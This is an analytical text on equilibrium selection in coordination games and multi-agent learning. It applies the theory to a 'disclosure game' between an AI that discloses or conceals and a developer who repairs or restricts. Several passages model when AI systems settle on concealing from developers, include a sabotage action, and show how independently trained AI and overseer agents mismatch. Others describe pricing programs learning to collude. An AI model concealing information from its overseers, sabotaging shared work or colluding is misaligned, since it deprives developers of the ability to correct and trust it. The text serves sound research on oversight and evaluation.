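The link to risk dominance holds for games with two actions. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, surveys results for larger games. If one action is the unique best response whenever at least half the others take it, a large enough population will settle on that action in the long run. Every 2×2 game with two strict equilibria has such an action, unless the equilibria are tied in risk dominance. Many larger games have none, and pairwise comparisons of risk dominance are then not enough to determine the long-run outcome.

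Even an action that nobody would deliberately choose can change the result. Weidenholzer attributes this objection to Kim and Wong and illustrates it with a small game that is easy to adapt to the disclosure game. Suppose a system can also sabotage the work it shares with its partner. The table gives the payoffs of the system that chooses the row.

| | Other discloses | Other conceals | Other sabotages |
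|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | 4 | 0 | −60 |
| Conceal | 3 | 2 | −120 |
| Sabotage | −180 | −180 | −180 |

Sabotage is worse than both other actions whatever the partner does, so no system chooses it except by mistake. If one of 30 concealing systems makes that mistake, each of the others faces 28 concealers and one saboteur. Concealing then gives each of them a total of 56 − 120, or −64, while disclosing gives −60. They all switch to disclosure, and the saboteur soon follows. One mistake is now enough to move the population from concealment to disclosure, while the reverse move still takes about ten, so the long-run prediction becomes disclosure.

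An analyst who leaves out rare and disastrous actions because they are dominated can therefore get the wrong answer. In the example, sabotage hurts a concealing partner more than a disclosing one. If it hurt a disclosing partner more, it would make disclosure easier to undo.

### How long the long run is

A long-run prediction is of little practical use if the population takes too long to reach the predicted state. Suppose each of the 30 systems makes a mistake on 5% of days. Ten or more mistakes, enough to end disclosure, then fall on the same day about once in 860,000 days, or roughly 2,400 years. The 20 mistakes needed to end concealment coincide less than once in 10¹⁸ days. With 300 systems, even the collapse of disclosure takes more than 10⁵⁰ days. A sizable population that starts out disclosing will therefore, for practical purposes, go on disclosing, although concealment is the stochastically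 stable state.

Kandori and colleagues recognised the problem and illustrated it with the QWERTY keyboard, an example Weidenholzer repeats. Many people regard the keyboard as inefficient, but it has too many users for individuals switching independently to displace it.

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that the time a population takes to reach the equilibrium favoured by evolution depends on who interacts with whom. In a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, history largely determines what people do, but evolutionary forces can plausibly determine the outcome when players interact only with a few neighbours.

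Suppose the 30 systems form a ring and each deals only with its two neighbours. A system with one disclosing and one concealing neighbour gets 2 on average by disclosing and 2.5 by concealing, so it conceals. If two adjacent systems conceal by mistake, each gives the other a reason to continue, and their outer neighbours join them the next day. At a 5% mistake rate, some adjacent pair errs on the same day about once a fortnight, and concealment then takes about another fortnight to spread round the ring. If two adjacent systems in a concealing ring disclose by mistake, each still has a concealing neighbour on its other side, so both go back to concealing. Undoing concealment throughout the ring takes at least 15 mistakes.

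The wait in the ring also does not grow with the population, because a longer ring has more adjacent pairs that might err. This answers the objection, but a developer would not welcome the answer, because disclosure that would last for millennia among systems that all deal with each other could disappear within weeks if each dealt with only two others.

Most real networks are neither rings nor groups where everyone meets everyone. *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games* (2009) bounds the rate of convergence on a general network using the network's "tilted cutwidth". This roughly measures how many links connect players who have switched to the new strategy with players who haven't, at the hardest stage of the strategy's spread.

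*Coordination and local interaction* (1998) gives the theory some experimental support. Subjects repeatedly played a three-player game with a payoff-dominant and a risk-dominant equilibrium. Those in fixed groups quickly coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while those who interacted with their neighbours around a circle eventually coordinated on the risk-dominant one.

Players who can choose their partners may avoid this result. Weidenholzer describes models in which players can change location as well as action. A discloser with concealing neighbours then leaves instead of switching to concealment, so the places where players conceal empty out and the population reaches the payoff-dominant equilibrium. If the better locations have limited room, some players remain in the others, and both equilibria can persist.

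### When the rate of mistakes depends on the equilibrium

The models so far assume that mistakes are equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, argue that the selection effect comes entirely from this assumption. In their example, two players get 8 each if both choose action 1 and 6 each if both choose action 2. If they choose differently, the one who chose action 1 gets 0 and the other gets 4. A player should choose action 1 only if the other player is at least 60% likely to choose it, so action 2 is risk-dominant and is selected when mistakes are equally likely in every state.

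But mistakes often represent experiments, and players who all choose action 1 have little reason to experiment because they already get the highest payoff in the game. Players stuck at a payoff of 6 might well try something else in the hope of reaching 8. Suppose the mistake rate is ε when the population is heading for action 2 and εᵃ when it is heading for action 1. If a is above 3/2, the prediction for a large population reverses, and action 1 becomes the long-run outcome.

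For the 30 systems, the same calculation compares ε¹⁰ᵃ, for undoing disclosure, with ε²⁰, for establishing it. Disclosure is selected if a is above 2. For example, if ε = 10%, disclosing systems must make mistakes less than 1% of the time.

Bergin and Lipman prove more generally that, however mistakes affect the process, one can choose small mistake rates that make the population spend nearly all its time at any given strict equilibrium, or divide its time among several in any proportion. Which equilibrium rare mistakes select, if any, therefore depends on how their rates are assumed to vary from one state to another.

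One reply is that the rates may vary only within limits. Bergin and Lipman themselves point out that the original prediction survives if the rates in different states stay in fixed proportion as they all shrink. But this result concerns the limit, and actual mistake rates are not infinitesimal. If the 30 systems err 5% of the time when concealing and 0.05% when disclosing, disclosure lasts more than 100,000 times as long as concealment. Concealment would last longer if both rates were far lower and still in a ratio of 100 to 1, but the observed population would not have those rates.

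Another reply, which Weidenholzer credits to Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, relies on local interaction. In a ring of 30 systems, two mistakes can undo disclosure, but undoing concealment takes at least 15. Reversing the prediction would therefore require an exponent a above 7.5, or above 75 in a ring of 300. In a large enough ring, reasonable differences in the mistake rates no longer change the prediction.

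Bergin and Lipman's preferred reply is to model why mistakes happen. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, do this for players who test their beliefs about each other from time to time against what they have seen. A player replaces a belief that fits the evidence badly. A player whose belief passes may still explore, and is more likely to do so when their payoff is low. As exploration becomes rare, the process settles on approximate equilibria in which the least satisfied player is as satisfied as possible.

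In the disclosure game, that player gets 4 at Disclose/Repair, 8/3 at the mixed equilibrium and 2 at Conceal/Restrict, so the process favours disclosure. A model with uniform mistakes predicts the opposite for the same payoffs.

The result depends on how each player converts payoffs into a tendency to explore. In one version of the game, the AI gets 5 from Conceal/Restrict and the developer still gets 2. If both players convert payoffs in the same way, Conceal/Restrict is unstable because the developer gets only 2, and the long-run outcome is Disclose/Repair. If the AI always has the stronger tendency to explore, Yang and Wu's result implies that the long-run outcome is Conceal/Restrict, which favours the AI.

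Experience could matter too. Bergin and Lipman cite work by Lawrence Blume in which players experiment less in a state as they visit it more often. Chance events early on can then lock players into either equilibrium.

### Learners that seek or avoid risk

Mistake rates are not the only feature of the players that can change the long-run outcome. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, give learners an attitude to risk. Instead of maximising the expected payoff E[R], each learner maximises

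(1/β) log E[exp(βR)].

For small β, this is approximately the expected payoff plus β/2 times the variance. Learners with a positive β like risk, those with a negative β dislike it, and a β of zero gives ordinary expected payoffs.

Mohammadi and colleagues' main example is a symmetric game with two actions. A player who chooses the first action gets 4 if the other player also chooses it and 0 otherwise. A player who chooses the second gets 3 if the other player also chooses it and 2 otherwise. Both choosing the first action is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, since each player gets 4 instead of 3. Both choosing the second is the safer equilibrium, since that action's worst payoff is 2 instead of 0. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that in large populations, the safer equilibrium is stochastically stable if learners are sufficiently risk-averse, and the payoff-dominant one is stochastically stable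 if they are sufficiently risk-seeking.

Their formula for the threshold can be used to find where the switch occurs. The table gives the share of the population that must take the risky action before a learner prefers it. If mistakes are equally likely in every state, the population tends towards the risky action in the long run when this share is below 50%.

| β | Game with rows (4, 0) and (2, 3) | Disclosure game | Long-run outcome |
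|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 77% | 88% | Safe |
| 0 | 60% | 67% | Safe |
| 0.28 | 50% | 50% | Switches here |
| 0.5 | 43% | 37% | Risky |

The two games switch at the same β because the safe action yields either 2 or 3 in both, and against an evenly split population it doesn't matter which partner gives which payoff. The switching point depends on how mistakes arise. Under logit choice, where mistakes that lose more payoff are less likely, both games switch at about 0.42.

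This effect cannot occur in some games. In a game with payoff rows (4, 1) and (0, 2), the first action leads to the better equilibrium and also has the better worst case. Mohammadi and colleagues show that this action is selected in a large enough population for every attitude to risk.

When mistakes are equally likely, the population still selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, but of a game with transformed payoffs. This is because maximising the formula above is equivalent to maximising the expected value of exp(βR) when β is positive, or minimising it when β is negative. If an analyst's payoffs already reflect how the players feel about gambles, as payoffs in game theory should, the analyst does not need to transform them. The transformation matters when the payoffs are amounts of money or training reward. An analyst who uses such amounts untransformed to call Conceal/Restrict risk-dominant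 has assumed that the learners are roughly risk-neutral.

### Imitation and the size of the population

In the examples with mistakes, each system best-responds to what the others did. If systems imitate the most successful one instead, the outcome can reverse again. Weidenholzer reports Robson and Vega-Redondo's result that imitation leads to the payoff-dominant equilibrium when members of a population meet in random pairs. In the disclosure game, two systems that disclose by mistake and happen to meet get 4 each. No system that conceals gets that much, so the others all copy them.

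Imitation can also do the reverse, as in a study of language models. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models (Qwen3-235B, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) play a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. They keep what they have left if the pool reaches 120; otherwise, each player loses everything with probability p. Nobody contributing is always an equilibrium. When p is at least 1/2, there are also equilibria that reach the target exactly, such as each player contributing a fair share of 20.

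Huynh and colleagues had the models play in groups of six copies of one model and in groups that mixed two models, then used the average payoffs to calculate which model would spread by imitation. In the calculation, a randomly chosen agent compares its payoff with another's and is more likely to adopt the other's model if the other has earned more. New models arrive so rarely that each takes over the population or disappears before the next arrives. The calculation gives each model a long-run weight.

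In a population of six, which forms a single group, most of the weight goes to Qwen3-235B, the model that contributes least relative to the others in its group. In a population of 30, whose members play in randomly drawn groups of six, selection favours Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributes exactly the fair share, when the risk is moderate or high. The shift from Qwen to Gemini already occurs with seven or eight agents. At low risk, selection favours Qwen in both populations.

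Selection in the single group makes the group worse at avoiding the loss. At p = 0.9, groups reach the target in 47% of games if the model is drawn according to its long-run weight, and in 76% if each of the five models is equally likely. Both figures are averages of how often six copies of the same model succeed, so they isolate the effect of the choice of model and don't describe new games played after a round of selection.

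Players in the same group share the same pool and the same risk, so whoever contributes less always earns more than the others, even when that makes the group miss its target. Qwen typically contributes 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last. If one such player joins five who contribute 20 each, the pool stops at 118, just short of the target. At p = 0.9, the five can then expect 2 units each, and the low contributor can expect 2.2. Within the group, contributing less looks like the better policy. It earns far less than the 20 that each player keeps in a group of six fair contributors, but an agent can make that comparison only if the population contains other groups.

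The disclosure game has the same feature. Suppose one system conceals, the rest disclose, and every system deals with every other. The concealer averages 3. In a population of two, its partner gets 0, so an operator who compares the pair will copy the concealer. The disclosers average 2.67 in a population of four, 3 in a population of five and 3.2 in a population of six. In populations of six or more, a lone concealer does worse than the disclosers, and imitation removes it. An operator who keeps whichever of a few cooperating systems scored best could therefore select for concealment that a comparison across many systems would have eliminated.

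Huynh and colleagues found that the favoured models stayed the same with larger populations and with stronger selection, but not with weak selection or when they removed one of the candidates. Which model wins by imitation thus depends on which others agents can copy, as well as on how many agents there are.

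## Which equilibrium reinforcement learning reaches

Reinforcement learning changes the policies themselves, whereas imitation changes only how common each one is. A program tries actions, observes the rewards and becomes more likely to choose the actions that produced the highest rewards. When several programs learn at once, each is part of the environment the others are learning about, so the policies they end up with depend on how they learn as well as on the payoffs.

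Pricing algorithms are a well-studied case. Suppose someone claims that a trained pricing algorithm "has an incentive to collude", meaning that it gains by keeping its price high while its rival does the same. Two sellers who can each charge a high or a low price are in a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs from the altered disclosure game, each gets 4 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one, while a seller who undercuts gets 5 and the rival gets 0. If they meet repeatedly and are patient enough, constant low prices are an equilibrium, and so are high prices sustained by grim trigger, the threat of permanent retaliation. Against a rival who always charges the low price, a seller loses 2 by charging the high price for a round. Against a grim-trigger rival, at a discount factor of 0.8, a seller who undercuts loses 7 over the whole game. The claim is therefore false in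 the first equilibrium and true in the second, and we can't tell from the payoffs which one training will produce.

### What two pricing programs learned

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. A Q-learning program keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), each estimating the total discounted profit from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each period it updates one entry:

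new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation).

Here α is the learning rate and δ = 0.95 is the discount factor. Each program chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, and stored both sellers' prices from the previous period. This gave 225 possible situations and 3,375 Q-values, one for each price in each situation. In period t, a program picked a price at random with probability e^(−βt) and otherwise picked the one with the highest Q. The programs could not communicate and had no information about the market at the start.

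Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of α and β. They counted a session as converged once neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods, and nearly all sessions converged. Average profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

Programs that learn badly might keep prices high because they overlook a profitable price cut, so Calvano and colleagues tested for a collusive equilibrium by computing each program's best response to its rival's final strategy. In about half of the sessions in the setting they examined most closely, both programs were best-responding in the situations that actually arose, and the average loss from failing to do so was only 0.2%. Profits were 85.4% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level in the sessions that reached equilibrium and 84.9%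 in all sessions, so mistakes don't explain the high profits. The programs had learned to punish a price cut for a limited time and then return gradually to high prices.

Most of the profit gain disappeared when punishment could not work. Cutting the discount factor to 0.35 reduced the gain to 16%, and the coarse price grid could account for up to 12 of those points. Programs with no memory of past prices also made only modest gains.

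In this market, training usually led to strategies under which cutting the price would raise profit little or not at all, but the strategies varied between sessions. Although the two programs were identical, they settled on the same price as each other in only 28% of sessions. In another 37% they settled on different prices, and in the rest their prices cycled.

### Objections about time and synchronisation

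Learning took from about 400,000 to several million periods, depending on how much the programs explored. In the middle of the range it took 850,000. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a study of pricing with deep learning, calculates that 850,000 periods would take more than three years at 30 price changes an hour, the most that Amazon's interface for sellers allowed. At one change an hour, they would take 97 years.

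Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) conclude in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on "timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, a profit 100 periods away is worth 0.6% of the same profit today, so a firm with that objective would care almost nothing about what its program does after 850,000 periods. They also object that the simulated competitors are committed to the same algorithm, with the same settings and possible prices, starting at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule outperforms it. Firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise this closely.

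Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged that the time scale was an open issue. They deliberately chose programs that learn slowly, and they report that prices started to rise long before the programs converged. A firm could also train its program in simulation before using it. Training in simulation answers the objection about time but strengthens the objection about synchronisation, because the program would face a different rival in the real market from the one it trained with.

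Other algorithms often reach the competitive equilibrium instead. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* proves that an important class of learning algorithms converges to it reliably, and finds in experiments that most of the widely used bandit algorithms do too. High prices appeared only when all sellers ran the same version of certain algorithms, and disappeared as the number of sellers grew. Standard bandit algorithms track how much profit each price has earned, not what rivals last charged, so they cannot make a high price conditional on a rival's. A claim about the incentives of "pricing algorithms" in general is therefore too broad to check.

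### Which equilibria learning can reach

Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that learning can settle on a very wide range of equilibria. Their result covers strict equilibria of repeated games in which players remember a fixed number of past rounds, provided that players would also lose by deviating after any history. If Q-learners start with values close enough to those of such an equilibrium, and their learning steps are small enough, then with probability as close to 1 as desired their preferred actions never change. Strictness matters because it leaves a margin, absent at a mixed equilibrium, between the values of the best and next-best actions, so small errors in the estimates can't reverse their order.

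A similar result holds for a family of methods that directly adjust the probabilities of actions, including gradient learning and the replicator dynamics. When players are patient and have enough memory, strict equilibria exist close to every combination of average payoffs that the folk theorem covers with pure-strategy punishments, and learning could settle on any of these equilibria.

The theorem describes what happens to learners already near an equilibrium, but not how likely they are to get there. For one class of games, Cartea, Chang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem* that their learners have some positive probability of reaching each such payoff combination, though that probability can be tiny. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues point out that the relative size of an equilibrium's basin of attraction could serve as its probability, but leave the sizes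 for future work.

The equilibrium that algorithms reach also depends on what they observe. In *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion*, Possnig (2026) shows that the policies algorithms learn in the long run correspond to the stable equilibria of a differential equation, and derives necessary and sufficient conditions for them to learn Nash equilibria in a repeated pricing game. Whether competition or collusion emerges depends on how the available information interacts with market conditions. Possnig uses this result to assess limits on the data that pricing algorithms may use. Such limits could change which equilibrium training reaches, and therefore the answer to the incentive question, without changing any firm's payoff function.

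Even with the game, the equilibria and the starting policies all fixed, two standard algorithms can disagree. In the original disclosure game, let x be the probability that the AI discloses and y the probability that the developer repairs. Under gradient learning, each player changes its probability at a rate proportional to its gain:

dx/dt = 3y − 2

dy/dt = 3x − 2.

Adding these shows that x + y moves away from 4/3. The basin of Disclose/Repair is therefore the region where x + y is above 4/3, which is 2/9 of all starting points, or 22%, compared with 26% under the replicator equations. Suppose the AI starts by disclosing 90% of the time and the developer by repairing 40% of the time. Replicator learning takes them to Disclose/Repair, as it did for populations with those shares, but gradient learning takes them to Conceal/Restrict. An analyst who knew the payoffs and these starting probabilities,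 but not the learning algorithm, could not tell whether the trained AI would have an incentive to conceal.

### How the learning rate changes the odds

Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, calculated basins for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players have a little memory. Each player knows only whether both cooperated in the previous round or at least one defected. That leaves four policies:

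| Policy | After both cooperated | After at least one defected |
|---|---|---|
| Constant defection | Defect | Defect |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect |
| Reverse trigger | Defect | Cooperate |
| Constant cooperation | Cooperate | Cooperate |

This grim trigger is more forgiving than the usual one because the players always have a small chance of acting at random. After a breakdown, both may happen to cooperate in the same round, and cooperation then resumes.

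The players learn in batches. During a batch, each player holds its policy fixed and estimates how well every action would do against the other's current policy. These estimates are nearly exact if the batches are long enough. When the discount factor lies between two limits, the best response to grim trigger is grim trigger, and the best response to each of the other three policies is constant defection. There are then only two equilibria, one where both players use grim trigger and one where both always defect. Outside those limits, the only equilibrium is for both to always defect.

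In the first case, players switch fully to their best response, though not always in the same batch. There are 16 possible pairs of starting policies. In one pair, both players use grim trigger and keep it. In six pairs, exactly one player uses grim trigger. That player's best response is defection, while the other's is grim trigger, so the outcome depends on who switches first, and the two equilibria are equally likely. The other nine pairs lead to defection. The basin of grim trigger is therefore (1 + 6/2)/16, or 1/4.

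When players update gradually, each one moves the values it acts on only a fraction α of the way towards the new estimates at the end of each batch. This fraction, the policy learning rate, doesn't affect the best responses or the equilibria, but a player may now pass through other policies on the way to its target. A player who always cooperates and is moving towards constant defection has to change its action in both situations. If it changes first in the situation where someone has defected, it uses grim trigger for a while, and if the other player is using grim trigger at the same time, both keep using it.

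Martucci and colleagues prove that the basin of grim trigger lies between 1/16 and 3/4 for every policy learning rate. The bounds come from counting the 16 possible starting pairs of strategies. The pair in which both players start with grim trigger always stays there, which gives the lower bound of 1/16. In four other pairs, both players would defect after mutual cooperation. Defecting in that situation is the best response to a player who would also defect, so neither learns to cooperate in it and these pairs never reach grim trigger. The remaining 11 pairs may or may not reach it, so the upper bound is 12/16, or 3/4.

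Slower updating can favour either equilibrium, as the case where one player always defects and the other uses grim trigger shows. The two strategies differ only in what they do after mutual cooperation. There, the defector initially values defecting more than cooperating, but updating shifts it towards cooperation with strength g, the amount it would lose by defecting against grim trigger. Updating shifts the grim-trigger player towards defection with strength h, the amount it would gain by defecting against a constant defector. Both initial preferences weaken until one reverses. If the defector's reverses first, both players end at grim trigger, and otherwise both always defect. If the sizes of the initial preferences are uniformly distributed between zero and the same maximum, the chance of ending at grim trigger is g/(2h) when g is at most h, and 1 − h/(2g) when g is larger.

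With the payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0 used above, and with very rare exploration, h is 2 and g is (3δ − 1)/(1 − δ):

| Discount factor δ | Pull towards cooperation, g | Pull towards defection, h | Chance of grim trigger, very slow updating | Chance of grim trigger, outright switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 2 | 8% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 7 | 2 | 86% | 50% |

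A player who switches outright responds only to which action is better, while one who updates slowly also responds to how much better it is, because a larger difference overturns an old preference sooner. Slow updating therefore helps cooperation when the players are patient enough to lose a lot from a breakdown, and hurts it when they are not. The percentages depend on the assumption about initial preferences. If the action values themselves are drawn uniformly at random, weak preferences are more common than strong ones and the 25% becomes 29%, but the switch still comes at 0.6.

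Martucci and colleagues could derive only bounds for the basin of grim trigger over all 16 starting pairs. For payoffs of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, with very patient players, very rare exploration and very slow updating, it lies between 34% and 69%, compared with 25% for outright switching. In one of their simulated settings, slowing the updates raised it by almost 150%, to about 62%. These simulations gave the players exact values instead of noisy estimates, and the game is about as small as a repeated game with memory can be, so the percentages should not be applied to a commercial pricing program or a language model. The mechanism may still apply to them. Engineers usually choose a low learning rate to keep training stable, and few would expect that choice to affect which equilibrium the program reaches.

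### Agents that dislike risk

A training objective can also include risk aversion. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, train agents towards a solution with two adjustable settings. Precision controls how consistently an agent favours better actions over worse ones, and τ controls how averse it is to uncertainty about what the others will do. With perfect precision and a τ of zero, the solution is a Nash equilibrium. One reason to avoid this case is that a tiny error in the estimated payoffs can make an algorithm jump from one Nash equilibrium to another, whereas their solution changes gradually.

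The effect of τ is clearest in a game where risk dominance does not select an equilibrium. In the tied version of the disclosure game, the safe action always yields 2 and the risky one yields 4 or 0. At a precision of 1 and a τ of zero, each player takes the risky action half the time in the solution. Raising τ to 0.5 lowers that to 19%, so a setting of the agents, rather than the payoffs, breaks the tie.

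This works only if the agents are imprecise enough. At a precision of 3, for either value of τ, the same game has one solution in which both players nearly always take the risk and another in which they almost never do. The analyst then has to consider again where training started to work out which solution it reaches.

Gonzales and colleagues also tested their agents on standard coordination tasks. The agents did about as well with their training partners as agents trained towards Nash equilibria did, and their behaviour was substantially more robust with unfamiliar partners.

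### When separately trained agents meet

An equilibrium strategy is a best response only to the other strategies in the same equilibrium, so an agent that has learned one can do badly with unfamiliar partners. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, treats the choice of which AI agent to deploy as a move in a game between developers. Suppose two teams each train a population of agents to behave fairly and stop when the population is stable. Each team's agents do well among themselves, but the two populations have probably settled on different equilibria, and when they meet the results could be disastrous.

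In Clifton's example, two players repeatedly play an unequal version of chicken, a game in which each wants the other to give way and both suffer if neither does. One fair-looking solution is to take turns giving way, which gives the players average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5. Another is to equalise their payoffs by using one outcome twelve times for every seven of the other. Either can be an equilibrium if the players punish departures from it. But an agent trained to take turns will punish an agent that follows the equal-payoff solution, because that agent departs from turn-taking.

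The disclosure game has a simpler mismatch. Suppose one team trains an AI against a simulated developer, and another trains an automated overseer against a simulated AI. If both use gradient learning from random starting policies, each run has a 2/9 chance of reaching Disclose/Repair. The trained AI and overseer then belong to different equilibria in 28 of 81 cases (35%). In half of those cases, a disclosing AI meets a restrictive overseer and the AI gets 0; in the other half, a concealing AI meets a trusting overseer and the overseer gets 0. Developers would not detect either problem by testing each system against its original training partner. Clifton concludes that developers can't establish an agent's safety by evaluating it in isolation from the other agents it will meet.

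Clifton adds that agents' beliefs can be incompatible, as well as their strategies. Suppose the target of a threat loses 4 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out, so it should give in if it thinks the threat is more than 40% likely to be real. If the threatener expects the target to put that chance at 50%, it will commit to the threat and make it. If the target actually puts the chance at 30%, it will refuse, and the threatener will carry out the threat. This would not have happened if both had used the same estimate, because the target would have given in at 50% and the threatener would have made no threat at 30%. Clifton suggests that developers could build a single agent together, agree on a compatible set of agents, or at least agree on procedures for settling strategies and beliefs when the stakes are high. All three require developers to cooperate before deployment.

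In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play, an early technical remedy for agents that share a goal but can't agree on conventions beforehand. During training, it randomly swaps the labels of equivalent actions for one of the partners, so that an agent can't learn to rely on an arbitrary choice. In the earlier pie game, agents trained in the ordinary way learn to pick one of the two indistinguishable 10s, and agents from separate runs often fail to match. With Other-Play they learn to pick the 9. But the designer has to know which actions are equivalent, and the method doesn't help in the disclosure game, where no relabelling turns one equilibrium into the other. The problem remains in more recent work, such as that on the language models that disagreed about whether a light meant "cat" or "dog". The approach of Gonzales and colleagues makes agents less sensitive to a partner's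 exact policy instead of helping them guess the convention.

### What to report about training

An incentive claim about a trained agent needs six facts about the training:

1. **The algorithm**, including what the agent observes and remembers.
2. **The initial policy.** Calvano and colleagues started each program with the values that would be right against a rival who priced at random. Starting from the values of a competitive equilibrium could have kept the programs there.
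3. **Exploration.** It can change the equilibria as well as the basins. In the game that Martucci and colleagues studied, with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, grim trigger requires a discount factor above 0.33 if exploration is very rare, but above 0.40 if players choose at random 10% of the time.
4. **The learning rate**, both for the estimates and for the policy if they differ.
5. **The training partners**, and whether the agent will meet the same ones in use.
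6. **The number of runs**, and how many ended at each equilibrium. If a quarter of runs lead to collusion, an analyst who does only ten has a 6% chance of seeing none.

For the pricing programs, the claim might then read, "Two copies of this program played 1,000 sessions with these settings, starting from values suited to random play. At the end of about half the sessions, neither copy could gain by changing its prices. Profits in those sessions averaged 85% of the way from competition to monopoly." This is much narrower than "pricing algorithms have an incentive to collude", and others can check it by repeating the sessions.

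## Predicted and observed choices by people and language models

An engineer can repeat a training run and count how often it reaches each equilibrium. People and deployed language models usually have habits already, so an analyst has to watch them play to learn which equilibrium they will choose. The original disclosure game alone would be a weak test, because an AI that discloses in it may be following payoff dominance or may just be aiming for the best joint result without considering equilibria.

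A better test uses several payoff tables for which the candidate rules predict different choices. In the four games below, the developer's payoffs mirror the AI's. The last column shows the prediction for an AI that wants to maximize the sum of both players' payoffs.

| AI's payoffs for disclosing (repair, restrict) | AI's payoffs for concealing (repair, restrict) | Payoff dominance | Risk dominance | Largest joint payoff |
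|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 3, 2 | Disclose | Conceal | Disclose |
| 1, 0 | 0, 2 | Conceal | Conceal | Conceal |
| 4, 0 | 1, 2 | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| 4, 0 | 5, 2 | Conceal | Conceal | Disclose |

The second game has the same best responses as the first, so a player who considers only its own gains and losses should play both the same way. The fourth game is the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium. An AI that discloses in that game either has a goal other than its stated payoff or has misunderstood the game. In either case, its disclosure in the first game is poor evidence that it selects equilibria by payoff dominance.

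The round matters too. First-round choices reflect what players expect of strangers, while later choices also reflect what has happened to them since.

### Minimum-effort games and stag hunts with people

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran the best-known experiment of this kind. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), groups of 14 to 16 students played a minimum-effort game for ten rounds. Each student chose a whole-number effort level from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. If everyone has chosen the same number, a student who goes one higher loses 10 cents because the lowest number stays the same, and a student who goes one lower saves 10 cents but loses 20. The game therefore has seven strict equilibria, from everyone at 1, worth 70 cents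 each, to everyone at 7, worth $1.30 each.

Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium in which everyone chooses 7, but only 31% of the 107 students chose 7 in the first round, and by the tenth round 72% were choosing 1. With the same payoffs, however, 12 of 14 fixed pairs reached the equilibrium in which both players choose 7.

Payoff dominance makes the same prediction for pairs and for large groups, so it can't explain the difference between them. Risk dominance comes closer. With only the choices 7 and 1, the two equilibria tie in a pair, because choosing 7 earns a student 60 cents more than choosing 1 if the partner chooses 7, and 60 cents less if the partner chooses 1. In a group of 15, choosing 7 is worthwhile only if the chance that all 14 others choose it is better than even. If they choose independently, each must be about 95% likely to choose 7. Of the four rules for larger groups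 described earlier, Güth's gives a tie here and the other three select 1.

The large groups behaved as the more cautious rules predict, while the pairs, facing a tie, chose the better equilibrium. But fixed pairs had another advantage, because a student who kept choosing 7 could show a single partner that it was safe to follow. In a group of 15, one high number usually changes nothing.

Battalio, Larry Samuelson and Van Huyck held the belief threshold constant and varied the stakes in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (2001). Students in cohorts of eight met in random pairs for 75 rounds and played one of three games:

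| Game | Both risky | Risky against safe | Safe against risky | Both safe | Belief threshold | Gain from playing safe if 60% of others take the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2R | 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 | 80% | 10 |
| R | 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 5 |
| 0.6R | 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 | 80% | 3 |

Payoff dominance selects the risky action in all three games and risk dominance selects the safe one, so neither criterion predicts a difference between the games. Yet the students were more likely to end at the safe equilibrium when the wrong choice cost more. This fits the learning models of the last two sections, in which larger payoff differences change behaviour faster. The test is not quite clean because the safe equilibrium also pays much more in 2R (40) than in 0.6R (12), so students in 0.6R had more to gain by holding out for the risky equilibrium.

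Results from a single payoff table can mislead, so Pedro Dal Bó, Guillaume Fréchette and Jeongbin Kim pooled data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments and added a new one with more systematic variation. They report in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (2021) that people hunt stag more often when stag is risk-dominant, but that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to do so. Choices depended on the size of stag's basin of attraction, which is one minus the belief threshold. The basin's size is 1/3 for disclosure in the disclosure game and 1/5 for the risky action in the three games above.

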